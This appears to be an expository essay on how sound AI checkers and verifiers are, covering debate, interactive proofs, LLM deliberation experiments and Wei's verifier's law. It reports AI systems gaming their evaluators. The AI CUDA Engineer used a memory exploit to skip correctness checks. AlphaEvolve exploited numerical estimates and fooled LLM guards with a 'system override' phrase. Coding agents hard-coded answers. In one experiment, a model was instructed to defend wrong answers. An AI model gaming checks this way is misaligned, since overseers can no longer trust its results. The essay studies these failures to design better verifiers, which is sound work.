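Fresh tests and audits require someone who can mark every case cheaply, or at least mark a case occasionally. Only people can judge whether a passage in a long legal contract is acceptable, and having them read the whole contract to produce a single training label would cost too much. The best-known proposal for such tasks is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models defend opposing claims, and a weaker judge decides between them. Debate relies on the two models being equally able and on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Later work found that a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is very hard to locate.

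*How to Avoid Debate*, a July 2026 proposal, removes the second model. It uses doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which the honest prover needs only a realistic amount of computing and the verifier needs much less. It treats the task as a fixed computation that occasionally queries an oracle, a black box that returns answers without showing how it reached them. The oracle can stand for human judgment or for a large database such as the web. The aim is for the verifier to query the oracle far less often than the full computation would.

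Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no protocol can do this for every computation. Intuitively, if the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. *How to Avoid Debate* therefore assumes that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

In the simplest version, the model runs the whole computation and records each question with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic hash of this record, so that it can't change the record later. It then uses a standard cryptographic protocol to prove that a record with this hash leads to the claimed result. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, the model reveals them, and people answer those questions themselves. The verifier rejects the result if any of their answers differs from the recorded one.

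Suppose the computation needs 10,000 human judgments, ε is 1%, and people answer 200 of the questions. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 match people's answers is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. With 600 questions, that bound falls to 0.24%. If at most 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still right.

This version is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, because a prover with unlimited power could break the hash. Two other protocols for robust computations are sound against every prover, but the verifier does more work. A fourth needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness, provided that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. It may suit databases, which people can convert into that form, but it could hardly suit human judgment, because the verifier's random question is a point in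 an abstract number system and might not correspond to anything a person could answer.

Robustness is a stronger requirement than it looks. A contract is acceptable only if every passage is, so one bad passage changes the result. With 1,000 passages, ε has to be below 1 in 1,000, and the protocol requires more than 2,000 judgments, while reading the whole contract takes 1,000. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps against scattered human mistakes. But if five people read each passage, changing three of the 5,000 answers is still enough to flip the verdict on one passage, and therefore on the whole contract.

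The honest model also has to predict what people would answer. If it predicts each judgment correctly 99% of the time, all 200 spot checks succeed only 13% of the time, so the protocol would usually reject good work. Allowing a few mismatches would help, though the verifier would then need more checks for the same assurance. The protocol also treats the human answers as correct by definition, so it can catch a model that misreports what people would say, but it can't detect when the people themselves are wrong.

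### Deliberation with a fallible checker

Zhang and colleagues make a person the verifier and allow for mistakes in the person's checks. In their example, an organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts. Before talking to the model, the organizer lists every requirement, such as that no two sessions with the same speaker overlap. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

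Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes one properly executed check, and let c be the lowest chance that the person executes it properly. Counting every slip as a pass, a false claim gets through a round with probability at most

$$\bar q=1-c\,(1-q).$$

Each pass multiplies a running score by $1/\bar q$, and one failure ends the review. If the organizer accepts only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5%, however the model adapts its answers. The organizer can also ask follow-up questions, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random.

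The bound covers every prover, but reaching it can take many checks. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that it requires more than 300 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 comparisons and miss a lone conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks are worthwhile when each has a good chance of exposing any error, as Freivalds's does. In a worked example with assumed error rates, a person who multiplies two matrices directly accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for five rounds of Freivalds's check. However, the lower bound on how often the person accepts a right product drops from 94% to 91%.

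Nobody has yet measured c for real people. An average success rate across participants would not establish it, because c would have to hold even against a model that gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse. The 5% also applies only to one review of one fixed claim, and a model that is allowed to revise and resubmit gets a new chance each time.

Most questions come with no list of requirements to draw from. Sedoc and colleagues tested a version of the idea in which one language model simply questions another. The producer gives an answer with three to five supporting claims. The checker then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim, and the exchange lasts at most 12 turns. An answer counts as reliable if the checker accepts it and the producer never changed it. Neither model is trained for this, and Sedoc and colleagues say that the guarantees of interactive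 proofs do not carry over.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, deliberation sorted answers fairly well. With GPT-5.4 as producer and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as checker, 97.6% of the answers in the reliable group were right, compared with 62.8% of the rest. For another producer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking whether eight independent samples agreed did about as well. All eight agreed on 72% of the questions, and their answer was right 91.5% of the time. Deliberation with Claude Haiku 4.5 as checker reached 84.2% accuracy on 77% of the questions, or 89.9% on 65% when Haiku had to raise at least one challenge. However, deliberation used fewer model calls and rejected 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples had agreed.

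Zhang and colleagues added a test with a dishonest producer. They gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases, and in 18 of 198 when Sonnet also knew that it faced a smaller model. The difference could be chance. Both rates are lower than Haiku's rate of accepting honest mistakes, which was 7 of 47, probably because honest mistakes occur on hard questions, where Haiku is weak too, whereas the wrong answers assigned to Sonnet were spread over the whole set. Sonnet could not learn from Haiku's verdicts, so these figures are averages for two sets of instructions and are weak evidence about a producer trained to win.

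Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, was much harder for both sides. The table shows how often the checker accepted the producer's first answer unchanged.

| Questions | Producer and checker | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
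| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

When Haiku checked Sonnet's answers to the harder questions, 15.2% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 18.7% of all Sonnet's answers before the review. Accepted answers were right 7.1 percentage points less often than the others. That gap is only just within what chance could produce, but there is no sign of the useful signal seen on GPQA. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. With the stronger pair, acceptance remained a useful signal, although Gemini still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

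Sedoc and colleagues regard such a collapse as a warning that the checker can't judge these answers reliably, and one that a user can get without knowing the right answers. But Zhang and colleagues point out that computing the gap requires correctness labels. On questions that nobody can yet answer, a user would see only which answers the checker accepted and which it rejected.

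## How the ordering of domains changes

A common way to predict what AI systems will learn next is to rank domains by how easy their outputs are to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

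Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict correlates as tightly as possible with quality ("low noise"), and the checker can rank many solutions by quality ("continuous reward"). He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five.

### What the criteria leave out

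None of the five properties concerns what a producer could get past the checker. Low noise comes closest, but it is measured as a correlation, which, like an accuracy, is an average over some set of outputs. The sorting test's verdicts closely matched correctness on programs by careful programmers, yet the test also passed the stored table.

Reddy and Karmakar analyse a case in which low noise would be enough. Suppose the checker's score and the true quality are both normally distributed with correlation ρ. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of N outputs then gains, on average, exactly ρ times what a perfect checker would have gained. To match a perfect checker with N candidates, the noisy one needs roughly

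$$N^{1/\rho^2}$$

candidates, although this formula overstates the cost when N is small. Noise here wastes effort but never makes selection harmful.

Their own experiments did not follow the model. A learned checker of small programs, with a correlation of about 0.5, achieved only 32% of what running the programs achieved at 4,096 candidates, not the 50% the model predicted. Language-model judges of real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 74% at 32 candidates, because they ranked the best programs well. Reddy and Karmakar's definition of a good verifier requires that an adversarially trained producer cannot systematically earn reward for false claims, a property missing from Wei's list.

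One could interpret low noise more broadly, as a correlation that holds on everything the model writes during training. That interpretation would include robustness, but nobody can measure the correlation before training because those outputs don't exist yet.

Continuous reward can even work against soundness. A score keeps rewarding apparent improvements after the producer has reached the true optimum, and all of those improvements are errors in the score. A pass-or-fail check avoids this because it gives no extra reward once an output is correct.

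### Accuracy and the cost of fooling

To see how the order changes, one can compare each domain's average accuracy on honest outputs with the effort a producer needs to obtain a false acceptance, relative to the effort of solving the task. Suppose that a correct solution costs S, that finding a flaw costs F, and that the flaw then works on m tasks at almost no further cost. The relative cost of fooling the checker is

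$$\frac{F}{m\,S}.$$

Solving the tasks takes less effort than fooling the checker when the ratio F/S is above 1, and more when it is below 1. If the checker never accepts a wrong output, the ratio is infinite. The ratio depends on the producer, and it falls as tasks get harder, because S grows while F may not. For example, nobody would hunt for a bug in a proof checker's kernel to pass a textbook exercise, but exploiting one may be the easiest way to "prove" a famous conjecture.

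No study measures all the domains below on both accuracy on honest outputs and soundness against an optimizing producer. Their order is a judgement based on evidence from different models, tasks and amounts of search.

### Exact certificates and formal proofs

An exact certificate is an output that a short calculation can confirm completely. To show that 8,633 is not prime, a producer can offer the factors 89 and 97, and the checker multiplies them. To show that a logical formula can be true, a producer can offer true-or-false values for its variables, and the checker substitutes them. A wrong output can pass only if the check itself has a mistake, no matter how the producer found the output. For example, a checker that did not exclude the factor 1 would accept 1 × p as proof that any prime p is composite.

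Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, obtained such certificates with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator's scores determine which programs are kept. One task was to choose as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible. AlphaEvolve found 112 after a few days. The check compares whole-number squared distances for 227,920 triples of points, so AlphaEvolve can't exploit rounding errors. Passing the check proves that 112 points are possible but not that 113 are impossible, and many impossibility claims have no known short certificate.

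*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of hard discovery problems in which deterministic programs check the candidates. A deterministic program always gives the same candidate the same verdict, but it is sound only if it checks the whole claim.

When someone other than the producer fixes the statement to be proved, a formal proof is nearly as strong as a certificate. The kernel checks every step, so a producer can exploit only bugs in the kernel or the software around it. In Lean, finding such bugs took capable models. If the producer also writes the statement, it can prove something easier, and leaving out a word may be enough to fool the checker. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) recommends using the kernel to check the proof and making people responsible for the statement. He considers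 a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof.

### Answers, tests and clocks

Rules that check a mathematics answer against an answer key compare only a single number or expression. Huang and colleagues found that such rules are seldom wrong when they accept an answer, but a producer can guess. A random guess passes a quarter of the time on a question with four options, and once in a thousand attempts if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With that many possible answers, the check is fairly sound about the answer, but it has no soundness about the reasoning because it never examines it.

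For code, Wei suggests that tests "with ample coverage" make any solution quick to check. Tests that cover honest mistakes well may still be easy to get around, as the stored table showed. In a blog post on verification, Keles points out that two people would be unlikely to write exactly the same tests for the same system. The meaning of a pass therefore depends on what one person thought to test. The producer can exploit whatever that person left out, and can do so far more easily if it sees the tests.

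Measured speed can be misleading, even though it looks more objective because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The harness, the program that runs the evaluation, gives the candidate some inputs, compares its results with those of a trusted version and records the time. The fastest program is one that does no work, so any gap in the correctness check can let a wrong program both pass and record an excellent time.

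In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves programs for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. It reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. After outside users questioned the results, the company acknowledged on its project page that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let programs avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company also reported other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and said that it had made the evaluation harness more robust and would revise its paper.

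A harness that computes the trusted result first and leaves it in memory can pass a program that does nothing, because the block of memory the program returns may still contain the right answer. Running the candidate first or overwriting the memory between runs fixes this flaw, which is unrelated to the clock's accuracy.

### AlphaEvolve's loopholes

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. The evolved programs usually searched for a construction within a time limit, say 100 seconds, rather than writing one down directly, so a single call to the language model could lead to millions of candidates. An evaluator that scores these candidates is exposed to far more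 optimization than one that marks a single answer.

In the earliest problem attempted, AlphaEvolve had to find a function f that overlaps well with shifted copies of itself. For each shift t between 0 and 1, the overlap is the integral of f(x)f(x + t). The score was the smallest overlap divided by the square of the integral of |f|. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

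For example, suppose a program estimates an integral from 0 to 1 by averaging the function's values at 1,000 fixed points. A function that is 0 at exactly those points and 1 everywhere else has an integral of 1, but the program computes 0. Because the overlap score divides by the square of an integral, a producer gains from any function that makes the program underestimate this integral without shrinking the overlap as much.

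Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width, though they did not rerun the problem. This works because the overlap of a step function with its shifted copy changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the width. The smallest overlap must therefore occur at one of finitely many shifts, and simple sums give it exactly.

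Another loophole involved no rounding errors. A graph is a set of points with some pairs joined by edges, and the task was to find, for each share of joined pairs, the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart of triangles against edges. The evaluator connected neighbouring points on the chart with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. AlphaEvolve soon got an area smaller than the true minimum.

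All the graphs were genuine, but the straight lines drawn between their points introduced an error. A graph with half of all pairs joined can avoid triangles entirely, while one with two thirds joined must have triangles in at least 22.2% of triples. Halfway between, at 58.3%, a straight line gives a minimum of 11.1%, but the known formula gives 11.9% because the true curve bulges above the line. AlphaEvolve had found positions for its points that made the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

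This time the researchers repaired the score. Removing edges never adds triangles, and adding edges raises the share of triangles by at most three times the rise in the share of edges. So the new evaluator drew a horizontal line leftward from each point and a line of slope 3 rightward, and scored the area under all of these lines. In the example above, it uses 22.2% at the halfway point until the producer supplies a better graph. The scored area is never smaller than the true one, whatever graphs the producer submits. This makes the score sound but less accurate, because it is too pessimistic between the points. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged to the right curve.

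In both cases, existing theorems set a limit on the true score, so the researchers could tell at once that something was wrong. Open problems often have no known limit close to the best result, so a small false improvement would look like a discovery.

The researchers protected other evaluators in advance. For seven infinitely long cylinders that must all touch one another, they required every contact to lie within a cube of side 100, so that solutions with nearly parallel cylinders could not rely on numerical inaccuracies far away. For a problem about where a function stays positive, they compared a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. They also designed a three-dimensional "sofa" that has to fit through a corridor with two turns. They estimated its volume at about 1.84 and rigorously bounded it at 1.81 or more.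 Even the bound is higher than the estimated volumes of the best earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

Some evaluators contained language models. In one puzzle, a program had to question three guards, played by cheap models, to find a prize of $110. AlphaEvolve quickly found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve reworded the questions for several rounds, then began to manipulate the guards. It finally earned the full $110 by telling them that a system override required them to speak the truth. The evaluator had marked down a correct answer, and the search then found a way to exploit the evaluator, much as the coding agents in *EvilGenie* hard-coded answers when the tests were faulty.

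Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier is critical. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later project with AlphaEvolve, likewise leaves the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. According to the paper, once the checker is correct, the producer may search by any method, from hard-coded patterns to random changes.

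### Judges, raters and later events

A model that grades proofs or essays evaluates the whole text, while an answer key or a test suite covers less. The model can be right well over 90% of the time on ordinary answers and still accept an empty opening phrase as a correct answer. Human raters offer some protection because they give a producer far fewer verdicts to learn from, but this protection is lost when developers instead optimize the producer against a reward model trained on the ratings.

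Predictions settled by later events do badly on Wei's list, because the check may take months or years. The verdict is also noisy. If a forecaster rightly gives an event a 70% chance, it still fails to happen 30% of the time. But the producer can't learn to exploit this noise. Suppose the penalty for a forecast p is the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is q, the average penalty is

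$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

and this is smallest when p = q. Reddy and Karmakar want to train models on rewards of this type, and they argue that reality "cannot be gamed, only predicted".

A producer can still exploit a checker that scores forecasts against real outcomes. The term q(1 − q) is close to zero for near-certain events, so a producer that chooses its own questions can score well by predicting events such as sunrise. A producer that can influence events can make its forecasts come true. Selecting forecasters by score also rewards luck. If 1,000 forecasters guess ten even-chance events at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. In Reddy and Karmakar's design, most of the reward comes from a learned model of the world that learns from settled predictions, so a producer could exploit that model before its own predictions settle.

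### The two orders compared

The table lists the domains roughly from most to least sound.

| Domain and checker | Accuracy on honest outputs | What fooling the checker takes | Movement when soundness replaces accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact certificates, complete check | Practically perfect | Impossible unless the check has a bug | Holds first place |
| Formal proof, statement fixed by someone else | Practically perfect | A software bug, usually far harder to find than a proof | Holds its place |
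| Numerical construction, exact arithmetic or proven bound | High, with some undervalued work | Impossible unless the check has a bug | Rises |
| Prediction settled by later events, questions fixed by someone else | Low for a single forecast | Luck, or influence over the event | Rises |
| Mathematics, final answer compared by rules | High, with some false rejections | A lucky guess | Holds for the answer, falls for the reasoning |
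| Code, fixed tests | High if the tests are good | Often less than solving, if the tests are visible or the task is hard | Falls |
| Code, measured speed | High | Often less than a real speedup | Falls |
| Numerical construction, sampled or rounded check | High | Little, under heavy search | Falls |
| Formal proof, producer writes the statement | High if the statement is an honest attempt | Choosing an easier statement | Falls far |
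| Answers rated by people | Moderate | Persuasive mistakes, though good measurements are scarce | Stays low |
| Proofs or essays graded by a model | Moderate to high | Sometimes a stock phrase | Falls far |

Most of the changes in rank depend on the kind of error a checker makes. A checker that errs only by rejecting good work loses accuracy but not soundness, so it moves up. Random errors do limited harm because a producer can't learn to cause them, so settled predictions also move up. A checker moves down if its false acceptances are rare among honest outputs but share a feature that a producer can learn. Certificates and formal proofs keep their ranks, but their lead over tests and model judges becomes much larger.

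The order of the lower half is uncertain because a careful human expert may be harder to fool than a weak test suite, and a strong model judge harder to fool than a hurried person.

Several domains appear twice because the checker matters more than the subject. A checker can score the same function with exact fractions or rounded arithmetic, and a kernel can check a proof of someone else's statement or of the producer's own. Results on Helff and colleagues' train puzzles were much better when the checker renamed the trains. Such details matter even in Wei's own example of a problem with all five properties, packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve's evaluator scored each arrangement by adding a penalty for overlaps to the size of the outer hexagon. The researchers had to make the penalty strong enough that no locally best arrangement contained an overlap.

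Wei observes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for instance by writing an answer key. Soundness needs a different kind of preparation, such as proving how fast the share of triangles can rise. Miranda believes formal languages could in principle express most of what people care about, even love. If so, many domains could move towards the top of the table, but only if someone other than the producer made sure the formal statements meant what people intended.

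### A crude exact check against an expert

Suppose that 10% of a producer's drafts are correct. A crude check rejects every wrong draft but accepts only 60% of the correct ones, so it is right on 96% of all drafts. An expert judge misjudges 2% of the correct drafts and 2% of the wrong ones, so the expert is right on 98% and ranks higher on accuracy.

Before any training, only 84% of the drafts that the expert accepts are correct, while all the drafts that pass the crude check are. If the expert's false acceptances share a feature that the producer can learn, training on the expert's verdicts could push that share towards zero. Training on the crude check mainly teaches the producer to write correct drafts in a form that the check recognises, as Egashira and colleagues' model did when it dropped the rejected formatting mark.

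The crude check therefore ranks higher as a training reward, but if it rejects every correct draft of a certain kind, the producer will never learn to write that kind. Reddy and Karmakar call this a legibility tax, because formats that are easy to check may exclude valid ideas that are hard to express formally. The expert is still the better choice for a single decision about work that nobody has optimized, if rejecting a good draft does as much harm as accepting a bad one.

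The order reverses when a check measures the wrong thing exactly. The sorting test compares lists exactly but accepts the stored table every time. An experienced programmer who reads the code will notice the table at once, and so is both more accurate than the test and harder to fool.

An exact check and an expert can be combined. If an output must pass both, the combined soundness error is at most the smaller of their two errors, but more correct work is rejected. If passing either one is enough, less correct work is rejected, but the soundness error is at least the larger of the two. In Huang and colleagues' training setup, which accepted outputs that passed either check, the rules correctly rejected the lone brace, but the language model then accepted it.
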